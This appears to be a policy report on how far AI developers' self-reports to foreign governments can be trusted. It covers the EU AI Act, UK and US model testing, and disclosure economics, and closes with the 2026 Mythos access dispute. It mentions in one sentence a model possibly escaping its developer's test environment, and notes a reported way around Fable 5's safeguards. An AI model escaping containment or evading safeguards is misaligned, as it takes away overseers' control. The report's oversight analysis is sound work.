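# Credibility of AI Developers' Self-Reports to Foreign Governments and International Bodies

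## What AI developers report abroad and who can check it

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have information about those models that governments want, such as how a model did on tests for dangerous skills, what it did that nobody intended, and what went wrong after release. Governments learn most of this from self-reports, meaning information about models, tests or incidents that the developer itself supplies. Most frontier developers are headquartered in the United States or China, so any other government must get this information mainly from companies based where its own inspectors and courts have little authority.

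A home regulator is an authority of the country where the developer has its headquarters. A foreign authority is a government body anywhere else that receives the developer's reports. The same office can fill either role, depending on the developer. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, is a foreign authority for OpenAI and something close to a home regulator for the French developer Mistral.

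A developer's self-report can mislead by omission, delay or framing, as well as by outright falsehood. Suppose a developer runs ten cyberattack tests on a new model, and the model succeeds at the two hardest. Reporting only the other eight tests would be omission. Reporting all ten three months after release, even though the results were ready before then, would be delay. Framing would be presenting true facts misleadingly, for instance by announcing that the model failed most of the tests and leaving the two successes to an appendix. Reporting that the model failed all ten would be a falsehood. A check that catches one of these may miss another. For example, rerunning a reported test can expose a false result, but it won't reveal a test that was left out of the report.

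The credibility of a report is how far it should change the mind of a careful reader. Probability theory makes this fairly exact. For a reassuring report about a model that may be dangerous:

odds of danger after the report = odds before × P(report | dangerous) ÷ P(report | safe)

Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a model can carry out serious cyberattacks, then reads a developer's report that it can't. Suppose also that developers would send such a report for 95% of safe models. If they would send it for only 5% of dangerous models, the official's estimate should fall to about 2%. If they would omit or soften the bad news for half of dangerous models, the estimate should fall only to about 18%. If they would send the same report whether or not the model was dangerous, the estimate should stay at 30%. These numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning. An honest developer's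 report can therefore have very little credibility if the reader can't distinguish it from one a less honest developer would have sent. The credibility of each reporting channel depends on what the recipient is allowed to check, as well as what it receives.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is probably the most extensive law requiring developers to report on their models to a foreign authority. Article 53 covers nearly all general-purpose models on the EU market. Their providers must keep technical documentation, but they have to give it to the AI Office only if the office asks. The documentation form covers architecture, training method, data sources, and the computing power and energy used, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they are in the Act's top class,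 models with systemic risk.

Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers must notify the Commission that they are building such a model, test it, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. In November 2025 the Commission published a form for these reports. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* describes the form as following the EU's Code of Practice. Under the Code, a developer must report the timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause. The deadlines depend on the severity of the incident.

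The Code of Practice, a voluntary document finished in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Developers benefit from signing it because the European Commission promised to focus enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the Code. Most of the relevant developers have signed. Meta refused in July 2025, citing "legal uncertainties", according to ITPro. Articles 53 and 55 still bind Meta, so it must show compliance some other way, but the AI Office can't count on getting Meta's information in the Code's format.

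The most important document in this system is the Model Report, which signatories send to the AI Office before releasing a model with systemic risk. It must describe the model and its behaviour, the risks the developer identified, how the developer analysed and reduced them, and why it judged the remaining risk acceptable, including the conditions under which that judgement would no longer hold. It must also include any reports from outside evaluators or explain why there are none. The Code also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can read what the model did instead of relying on a score. This is a modest safeguard against misleading presentation of results, but a weaker one against omission, because the developer draws the samples and decides which tests were relevant.

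Signatories must also give the AI Office a complete, unredacted copy of their Safety and Security Framework, the standing policy behind the Model Reports. The public gets less information. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, describes itself as the public summary of the framework OpenAI keeps for EU purposes.

That document shows how much judgement stays with the company doing the reporting. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether the Model Report for its most capable models needs an update. It treats an update as unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. OpenAI's own staff also analyse whether an incident meets the legal test for a report. The company's method for harmful manipulation, one of its four risk categories, is still "exploratory",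 and it thinks monitoring after release works better for this risk than testing before release. These decisions may be reasonable, but each affects what officials in Brussels learn, and they can see the outcome more easily than the reasons for it. OpenAI's European subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, is responsible for compliance with the Code.

The AI Office could ask questions about the earliest Model Reports but could not compel answers, because developers' duties began on 2 August 2025 and the office's enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, demand access to a model to test it, require safety measures, fine a developer and order a model off the market. The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that technical dialogue with developers is still its first choice, with the formal powers in reserve for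 when dialogue isn't enough. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and it also opened channels for whistleblowers and complaints.

Officials can have the power to check developers' reports without having used it. An open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. That month, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been. This request lends the letter some support, because it suggests that the mandatory incident reports had not given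 officials a count they trusted.

### The United Kingdom, Seoul, the OECD and the UN

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, runs its own tests on advanced models. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind give it access, often before release. Because the institute produces its own evidence, this channel is better than most at catching a false or flattering test result. However, no law obliges developers to give the institute access, so they can influence which version the testers see, for how long and with which safeguards switched off. Staffing is another limit. Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* quotes an evaluator who several times saw British government counterparts leave abruptly for jobs at OpenAI.

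The Frontier AI Safety Commitments came out of the AI summit that South Korea and Britain hosted in Seoul in May 2024. The first sixteen signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and to be open about how it applies the framework. The commitments have no secretariat and name no authority to which the companies report, so in effect they report to the public. For details too sensitive to publish, the text suggests sharing with trusted actors and mentions the companies' "respective home governments". It does not mention foreign governments separately, even though they were the audience at the summit.

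The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs the nearest thing to an international reporting system. It grew out of the G7's Hiroshima process, which in 2023 produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework for that code, a seven-part questionnaire covering topics such as how a company identifies risks, secures its systems, handles incidents and labels AI-generated content. Companies choose whether to answer, and the OECD publishes the answers. The first batch, in April 2025, came from about twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

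These reports are of limited use to an official who is worried about a particular model. They mostly describe an organisation's practices, so a company can answer every question accurately without revealing anything about what its newest model did in testing. The OECD can't demand the underlying records or access to the model. The answers get what credibility they have from being published, because a former employee, a journalist or a rival can compare them with what they know. Publication therefore discourages outright falsehood, but it only weakly discourages omission, since few outsiders know what a full answer would have contained.

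No UN body has a mandate to receive company reports. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of forty experts on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel is meant to assess existing research, and the Dialogue is a forum for governments and others. Both could cite company documents, but they cannot require companies to provide them. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the November open letter urged the EU to support it, but the board has not been created.

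### What developers report at home

US developers have a closer channel to their own government, and on paper it is just as voluntary. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under agreements with their developers. (It was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, in autumn 2026, after an order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" throughout the executive branch.) In May 2026 CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The companies provide versions with fewer safeguards or none, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tech Newsday's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to share AI models with U.S. government*. This lets testers see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

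A White House order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a second route. The National Security Agency uses classified tests of cyber capability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order bars its use to create mandatory licensing.

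This arrangement may not be voluntary in practice. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department put Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models under export controls, which forced them out of public use. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress concludes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the scheme is effectively a licensing system. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but its argument rests mainly on the sequence of events. A developer deciding whether to cooperate with Washington now knows that a dispute can force its models out of public use. No foreign authority relying on voluntary access has shown comparable leverage.

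The government finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, so outsiders can't say much more about the scheme. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists among the unknowns whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. UK AISI's access could depend on the answer. CAISI's official role includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page. Who in Washington directs the testing has also become less clear. In November 2026 the Associated Press disclosed, in a story PBS News ran as *AP sources* (2026), that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

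The binding duties in the United States come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Both laws provide for penalties, but neither gives officials a right to test a model. OpenAI uses the same kind of document in both the EU and California, calling it a Model Report in the first and a transparency report in the second. It has also proposed a federal law that would adopt the substance of the state laws and override them, so the state duties may not last (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

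Some developers have made their own promises to notify governments. In a November 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic had committed to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" when a model needs stronger protections than the company's second safety level provides. Google DeepMind aimed to tell "appropriate government authorities" about models that pose serious unmitigated risks. The institute found no such commitment from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

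Chinese rules from 2023 require providers of generative AI services to remove unlawful content, correct the model where necessary and report the matter to the Chinese authorities. Services that could sway public opinion also need a security assessment and must register their algorithms. Officials may inspect a service, and the provider then has to explain its training data and how its algorithms work. These powers to check are considerable, but the Future of Life Institute points out that the incident rules concern unlawful content and aren't directly tied to catastrophic risks. Foreign authorities have no part in this process, but they can examine many Chinese models directly. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with downloadable weights in June 2026, so CAISI could assess it without relying on a report from the company.

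Across all these channels, national governments and the EU hold almost all the power to test models, so more international bodies have to take more of what developers report on trust.

| Channel | What the developer supplies | Legal force | Recipient's power to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Documentation on request; notice of models with systemic risk; serious incidents | Binding | Since August 2026: demand information, test models, fine, restrict or withdraw |
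| EU Code of Practice | Safety framework and Model Reports | Voluntary to sign; a way to meet binding duties | The AI Office's powers under the Act |
| UK AISI | Access to models, often before release | Voluntary | Own tests, within the access the developer grants |
| Seoul commitments | Published safety frameworks | Voluntary | None; no designated recipient |
| OECD Hiroshima framework | Published answers to a questionnaire | Voluntary | None |
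| UN panel and Dialogue | No company reports | No reporting duty | None |
| CAISI and the 2026 US order | Access to models before release | Voluntary on paper | Own tests, some of them classified |
| California SB 53; New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Published frameworks and model reports; incident reports to the state | Binding | Penalties; no right to test models |
| Chinese rules of 2023 | Incident reports, security assessments, algorithm registration | Binding | Inspection; explanations of data and algorithms |

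## When omitting, delaying or framing a disclosure pays

Most reporting channels leave a developer some choice about what a government learns, and when. The developer gains by misusing that choice when an honest report would hurt its interests and the truth is unlikely to come out another way. Economists have studied this problem since about 1980, mostly for shops and listed companies. Their first result was very optimistic, and the reasons it fails explain a good deal about AI reporting.

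### Why silence should give a firm away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a hypothetical seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds at most 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie, and anyone can check the number later for free. If the seller promises "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Sellers foresee this, so they disclose the true number.

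Economists use the term "unravelling" for a process in which each disclosure makes silence look worse, until almost everyone discloses. Suppose five developers each hold a different safety grade for their newest model, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and officials assume that a silent developer has the average grade of all the silent ones. If everyone kept quiet, that average would be 3, so the developers with a 4 and a 5 do better by publishing. The average among the rest is then 2, so the developer with a 3 publishes. That lowers the average to 1.5, so the developer with a 2 publishes. Only the worst developer stays silent, and officials can infer that its grade is 1.

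Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for any interested party trying to sway a decision-maker, including a regulated firm facing its regulator. As he acknowledged, his proof assumes that the decision-maker can verify each reported fact and also the statement "I have reported everything I know." Regulators can rarely do that. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, asks whether a developer ran a test on earlier versions of a model and left it out. This is the right question, but readers can't verify the answer.

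Unravelling should work best for scores on public benchmarks, since anyone with access to a released model can rerun the test. A developer that leaves a standard benchmark out of its launch announcement invites the inference that its model scored poorly. Unravelling works much less well elsewhere. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026), an experimental study of AI markets, cites research showing that sellers disclose selectively, delay or bury bad news, and add complexity that hides what matters. It predicts the same for voluntary model cards, the summaries that developers publish with their models.

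### What lets bad news stay hidden

Disclosure may hurt a developer even when the news is good. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that this is enough to stop the unravelling, because silence then has an innocent explanation. In lecture slides on his model, Zhu explains that managers release information above a certain quality threshold and withhold the rest. In the example of the five developers, suppose that publishing sets a developer back by the equivalent of 1.2 grades. The developers with a 5 and a 4 still publish. The average among the other three is 2, and the developer with a 3 would be left with only 1.8 if it published, so it stays silent and outsiders can't distinguish it from the two below it. This fits AI disclosures that give away something valuable, such as details of training methods or of a security weakness.

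Readers may also doubt whether the firm has the information. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information that isn't commercially sensitive, such as earnings forecasts. His best-known answer is that outsiders can't tell a manager who is hiding something from one who has nothing to report. Suppose half of all developers never ran the safety test, and that this half has the same spread of true grades as the other. Developers that ran it and got a 1 or a 2 can stay silent and be mistaken for those that didn't, and an official's best guess at a silent developer's grade is about 2.6.

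This describes dangerous-capability tests and near misses quite well. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on what they publish, found that only 4 of 13 both assessed risks before release and reported the results at release. An outsider can't tell whether each of the other nine skipped the tests or withheld the results.

The third exception is a claim that nobody can verify. Grossman's example is a doctor who says, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world." A developer's statements that it has a strong safety culture, or that it judged the remaining risk acceptable, are often impossible to verify too. Economists call such unverifiable statements cheap talk when they also take no effort or resources to make.

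Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 how much information cheap talk can convey. In a simple case, a model's danger lies on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and an official sets restrictions equal to the danger she expects. The developer wants restrictions lower than the true danger by an amount b. If b is 0.1, the official can't believe a precise figure, but she can believe a report of whether the danger is above or below 0.7. At exactly 0.7, the developer wants restrictions of 0.6. Reporting "low" would bring restrictions of 0.35 and reporting "high" would bring 0.85, which are equally far from 0.6, so the developer has no reason to prefer either. As b grows, "low" covers more of the scale, and once b reaches 0.25 the developer's reports carry no information.

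*Three Ceilings* (2026) notes, in a discussion of AI in professional services, that disclosure can't separate good firms from bad ones if it costs both the same. A long, well-produced safety framework costs a careless developer about as much as a careful one, so spending money on a report doesn't by itself show that the developer is careful.

### The reporting threshold

Now take a single developer that has found something bad, such as a model's unexpected success at a dangerous task. Let L be what it loses if an authority learns of this, for instance through a delayed launch or a lawsuit. If the developer reports, it pays L for certain. If it withholds the fact and the truth comes out anyway, it pays L plus a fine F plus S, the cost of lost trust. Let q be the discovery probability, the chance that the fact comes to light by some route other than the developer's report. Withholding then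 costs q(L + F + S) on average, so a developer that cares only about money reports when

q > L ÷ (L + F + S)

With invented figures of L = €200 million, F = €150 million and S = €50 million, the threshold is 200 ÷ 400, or 0.5, so the developer reports only if it thinks discovery is more likely than not. If the chance of discovery (q) is 0.2, the fine (F) and the lost trust (S) must together exceed €800 million before reporting pays, compared with the €200 million in the example. If q is 0.05, they must exceed €3.8 billion. Regulators therefore need much larger penalties when discovery is unlikely. Both q and F tend to be lower abroad than at home.

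The rule can mislead, partly because it assumes that L is the same whether the developer discloses a problem or someone else exposes it, which is often untrue. A developer that keeps quiet may have time to fix the problem, so that eventual discovery costs it less. If the loss on discovery falls to €100 million, the threshold rises to 200 ÷ 300, or about 0.67.

The rule also treats q as fixed, although it depends partly on how hard people look. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, add a whistleblower who can investigate a firm at a cost and earns a reward for proving concealment. In their model, some concealment always remains, however large the penalty. The intuition is that if firms never hid anything, nobody would investigate, and hiding would become safe again.

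*Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) finds that tougher enforcement can backfire, with companies sometimes withholding more when damages or the chance of detection rise. Investors who expect compensation if a company turns out to have hidden something may pay more for its shares, which makes silence more attractive. A fine paid to a government shouldn't have this effect, because it doesn't compensate shareholders. Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer (2024) raise a broader concern with a model in which managers disclose less when more news comes from outside sources. An authority that builds up its own sources may therefore hear less from developers, though it could still learn more overall.

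An authority can also vary q from one report to another. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) presents a formal model, not specific to AI, in which the chance of an audit depends on what the agent reported. Applied to AI, this suggests checking reassuring reports hardest, since a developer has little reason to invent bad news about its own model. However, the formal model assumes a very large population of agents, and there are only a handful of frontier developers.

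### When waiting pays

A developer that would never bury a finding for good may still sit on it for a while. It expects to pay L in the end either way, so what matters is the gain from one more day of silence, g, against the chance of discovery that day, h. Waiting pays as long as

g > h × (F + S)

With the same invented penalties of €200 million and a daily discovery chance of 0.1%, each day of silence costs the developer an expected €200,000. If silence protects a launch worth €1 million a day, the developer waits, with only about a 9% risk of exposure over 90 days. L affects the rule only through g, so the developer may delay even a disclosure that would cost it fairly little if the timing is awkward. The calculation stays the same each day until g falls or h rises, so one would expect disclosures just after a launch or a funding round, or when a journalist starts calling.

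Marinovic and Varas base their theory on the same comparison. At each moment, a firm's cost of hiding bad news is the rate at which outside news arrives multiplied by the expected penalty. They mention the drug maker GlaxoSmithKline, which agreed in 2012 to plead guilty and pay $3 billion for withholding information about the heart risks of its diabetes drug Avandia. A medical journal had published evidence of the risk in 2007, and four employees told the government about two earlier internal studies.

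They also find that a firm whose asset has a fixed lifespan, such as a patented drug, tends to hold back bad news until near the end of that lifespan and then release it in a cluster. They knew of no test of this prediction. It could matter a lot for AI, because developers replace their models within months. As a model's successor approaches, the developer loses less by admitting a flaw, but the admission also becomes less useful to an official deciding whether people should be using the model.

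### Lighter penalties for those who come forward

Many authorities reduce penalties for firms that report themselves. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) set out the standard theory in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. They credit Arun Malik with an independent analysis of self-reporting on pollution, published in 1993. In the standard theory, offenders report if and only if the reduced sanction is no more than the full sanction multiplied by the chance that the authority examines them. If that chance is 20% and the full fine is €100 million, they report when the reduced fine is €20 million or less.

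Kaplow and Shavell recommend setting r, the penalty for offenders who report themselves, equal to p × s, the probability of being caught times the penalty if caught. Offenders then expect the same penalty as before, so the law deters just as much, but the authority no longer has to examine those who confess. A lower r would still bring in reports, but the law would deter less because offenders would expect a smaller penalty.

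Their offenders lose only the reduced fine by confessing, but for an AI developer the fine may be the smaller part of the loss. If R is the fine that a self-reporting developer pays, the threshold becomes (L + R) ÷ (L + F + S). The earlier figure of 0.5 is for a complete amnesty (R = 0). If a developer that reports must still pay €50 million, the threshold rises to 0.625. If q is only 0.2, even a complete amnesty isn't enough to make this developer report. The authority would also have to quadruple the combined penalty for concealment to €800 million, or cut L from €200 million to €50 million.

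Cutting L is often more realistic, and EU aviation law already does this. It requires safety events to be reported, but removes names and protects the person reporting from punishment. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes these rules and argues for something similar under the AI Act. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours, which would legally protect those who disclose a risk before they have a fix for it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes that incident reporting may work better with safe harbours, or when reporters have a shared interest in learning about the risk. However, a safe harbour may also prevent people harmed by the model from suing.

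Leniency can also raise q. Competition authorities typically offer full immunity, or a large cut in fines, to the first member of a cartel that confesses with evidence, according to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026). Each member then has to worry that another will confess first. AI developers could face the same pressure when an outside evaluator, a cloud provider or a customer also knows about an incident, but they won't face it over a test result that never left their own servers.

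### Why framing is the cheapest course

A developer that frames a disclosure avoids most of the losses in the threshold rule. If every sentence in a report is true, an authority will struggle to justify a fine, and the developer can plausibly call a misleading emphasis an editorial choice. The bad news may also do little damage if few readers notice it. The developer usually chooses the test, decides what counts as a worrying score and assigns events to reporting categories, and it can use each of these choices to shape the result.

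The choice of test may matter most, because it comes before there is anything to report. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a prosecutor who must by law report everything an investigation finds, but who decides how to investigate. The judge initially puts the chance of guilt at 30%, and convicts if guilt seems at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. After an incriminating result, the judge puts the chance of guilt at exactly 50%, so she convicts. The prosecutor hides nothing, yet the judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty.

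A developer can get more models approved by choosing a less accurate test. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous and will allow its release if a test lowers that to 20% or less. A perfect test would pass 70% of models. If the developer instead uses a test that passes every safe model and about 58% of dangerous ones, a pass lowers the official's estimate to exactly 20%, and 87.5% of models are released. The official can guard against this only by having a say in the choice of test.

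Developers can also run several tests and choose which results to report. Milgrom showed that if a reader can absorb only a limited number of facts, the sender fills that limit with the most favourable ones. A very long safety report puts a small government office in roughly this position. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates how developers and testers behave, and includes a related practice called best-of-N selection, in which a developer tries several versions and publishes the best result. If a dangerous model has a one-in-five chance of looking safe on any single run, the developer has a 67% chance of getting at least one reassuring result from five independent runs. The paper also outlines, but does not run, a simulation of whether mandatory transparency would change developers' conduct or only how they describe it.

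Evaluation results also depend on which version of the model is tested. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that developers should report results from both before and after they add safeguards, because a finished model's refusals can hide what it is able to do.

Dye (2013) models what happens when the law raises the level of importance at which a company must report a fact. If this threshold starts low, raising it leads companies to disclose less. If it is already high, raising it further leads them to disclose more, because investors become so suspicious of silence that they mark down the shares of silent companies. AI regulators who narrow the definition of a serious incident should probably expect only the first effect, because a government office cannot mark down a company's shares for silence and may not even know that there was an incident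 to classify.

Most rules do little to limit how developers omit, delay or frame disclosures. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) surveys disclosure rules for automated decisions in areas such as insurance and public services. These rules usually require documentation, and provide access to test the system only on request or in some cases. A firm that writes the documentation also chooses what to emphasise.

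### What reporting costs an AI developer

The most obvious reason to withhold information is the threat of litigation. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that companies disclose less about risks than about capabilities, and suggests this is because capability scores help to sell a model, while risk findings could help customers to sue. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) counted 7 US securities class actions over allegedly misleading statements about AI in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in 2025 by the time they wrote. These suits target falsely positive statements more than candid ones, so they should raise F as well as L.

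Companies have more to gain from omitting, delaying or softening bad news before a share offering, because a bad report then lowers the price of every share sold. Strauss and colleagues also examined more than 7,800 AI-related 8-K filings, the forms on which US public companies announce important events, and found about two-thirds of them overwhelmingly positive. This matches the theory's prediction but is weak evidence of concealment, because companies also use these filings for promotion and may simply have had good news.

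Competition gives developers another reason to withhold findings. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that compete for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. If every laboratory published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In an illustrative calibration, three racing laboratories get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. Full disclosure helps the group in this model because it removes each laboratory's private lead, but this also gives each laboratory a strong reason not to disclose first. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a partial solution in which developers would give commercially sensitive details only to governments,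 and would receive safety information from other developers only if they contributed their own.

Attackers can also learn about a flaw from a report and exploit it in systems that nobody has fixed yet. This risk is a reasonable argument for keeping a report from the public, but a weaker one for keeping it from a government that can protect the information. The argument may also be getting weaker, because withholding a report protects nobody if attackers would find the flaw anyway. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of AI releases, argues that they will, as AI makes searching for flaws almost effortless.

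A firm loses less on balance by being candid when it has a reputation to protect and will deal with the same regulator again. Reporting bad results honestly makes its later good reports more believable, and the regulator may go easier on a firm that comes forward. *Self-Policing and Targeted Enforcement*, a study of US environmental policy, faults earlier models for ignoring the effect of self-reporting on later enforcement.

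Long relationships don't guarantee full reports. In *Relational Communication*, Kolotilin and Li (2019) study an informed party that deals repeatedly with a decision-maker and can make voluntary payments to it. Complete honesty is always possible in their model, but if the decision-maker reacts strongly to information, the relationship works best when the informed party doesn't distinguish between the extreme cases, because those most tempt the decision-maker to break their understanding. A developer and a regulator on good terms might settle into the same habit, even though the extreme cases matter most in AI safety.

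### Conviction, habit and ignorance

Some people at AI companies report because they think it's right or because a form is due, without multiplying probabilities by fines. The theory can accommodate this. If the developer in the main example would pay €100 million to avoid being a company that hides things, its net cost of reporting halves and its threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.25. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) assumes that only the firm knows its cost of disclosure, which can even be a benefit, and shows that uncertainty about this cost can lead firms to disclose unfavourable news systematically.

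So a voluntary admission of bad news doesn't refute the theory, and it is some evidence that the company finds it easy to be candid. But officials can't observe a company's conviction directly, and that conviction may weaken as the stakes rise. A developer that readily reports small incidents has not yet shown what it would do with a finding that could prevent a launch.

The more damaging objection is that developers often don't know the facts. The threshold rule applies once a developer knows about a problem, but the developer also decides whether to look for one. Suppose a test costs €2 million and has a 10% chance of finding a problem that would cost €200 million to report. A company that would certainly report the problem expects to lose €22 million by testing. If it doesn't test, and the problem, if it exists, has a 20% chance of surfacing anyway, the company expects to lose only €4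 million. It pays no fine for concealment because it concealed nothing. These figures leave out the benefit of finding a problem early enough to fix it, which may be large. Without that benefit, a heavier fine for concealment doesn't encourage testing, and it makes testing less attractive to any company that might hide the result.

Companies may also withhold information after an incident. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, cites evidence from cyber insurance that companies suppress forensic findings to avoid creating a record of negligence, and predicts that AI companies will do the same. The US Environmental Protection Agency tries to counter this kind of incentive by reducing penalties for firms that voluntarily audit themselves and report the violations they find. Friesen (2000) evaluates this policy in *Creating Incentives for Industry Self-Policing*.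 The AI Act addresses the problem more directly by requiring developers to test models with systemic risk.

A conscientious developer can still underestimate its own model, because testers may not find the prompts or tools that bring out a dangerous ability. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* recommends treating test results as lower bounds on what a model can do. An official who reads that a model did not show a dangerous ability in testing should therefore allow for the chance that the developer sincerely but wrongly believes the model lacks it. Penalties for dishonesty would not correct that mistake.

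## Why foreign authorities are told less than home regulators

A developer may tell EU regulators less than it tells the US government because it prefers to, or because a government with power over it forbids it to share. EU regulators can't see the difference from the outside, but the two cases call for different responses. Larger fines or firmer promises of confidentiality might persuade a developer that is choosing to withhold information. They do little when a developer is forbidden to share it, because the developer would have to break one country's rules to satisfy another's. EU officials then have to negotiate with the other government.

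An authority can have access to a model without disclosure from its developer, or the reverse. Access lets the authority run its own tests, while disclosure gives it facts that only the developer holds, such as what went wrong in training or how many incidents followed release. A tester with a week's access can find out how well a model attacks computer networks, but not whether it ever escaped from the developer's own test environment.

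Most of the public evidence comes from a dispute in 2026 over Anthropic's Mythos models, and nearly all of it concerns access.

### The Mythos dispute

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company offered it only to Project Glasswing, a group of selected organisations that used it to fix weaknesses in their own systems. UK AISI, a foreign authority for Anthropic, also had access and published its results on 13 April, as MLex reported in *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds* (2026). According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

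The European Commission also spent the spring asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. On 6 May the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, confirmed to a committee of the European Parliament that talks with Anthropic had not produced access, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic had declined an invitation to meet members of the Parliament, reportedly because of the short notice. That month 30 members from six political groups wrote to the Commission, calling for access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco on 28 May. That weekend Anthropic told the Commission that it would let ENISA join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*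 (2026).

Anthropic was probably not the only obstacle. Quartz relays a Bloomberg report that Washington had blocked at least some of the company's earlier attempts to widen the programme, and a CNBC report that Anthropic considered clearance from Washington a precondition for giving any foreign government access. The European side wasn't ready either. After the offer, the talks turned to how the EU could guarantee secure access on its side, according to Pisonero Hernández in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

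On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a more heavily safeguarded version of its new Mythos 5, to the general public. On 12 June the US government ordered it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern, which the company understood to be a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't verify customers' nationality on shared cloud systems, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to TNW's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", while the Commission took its own case to the White House.

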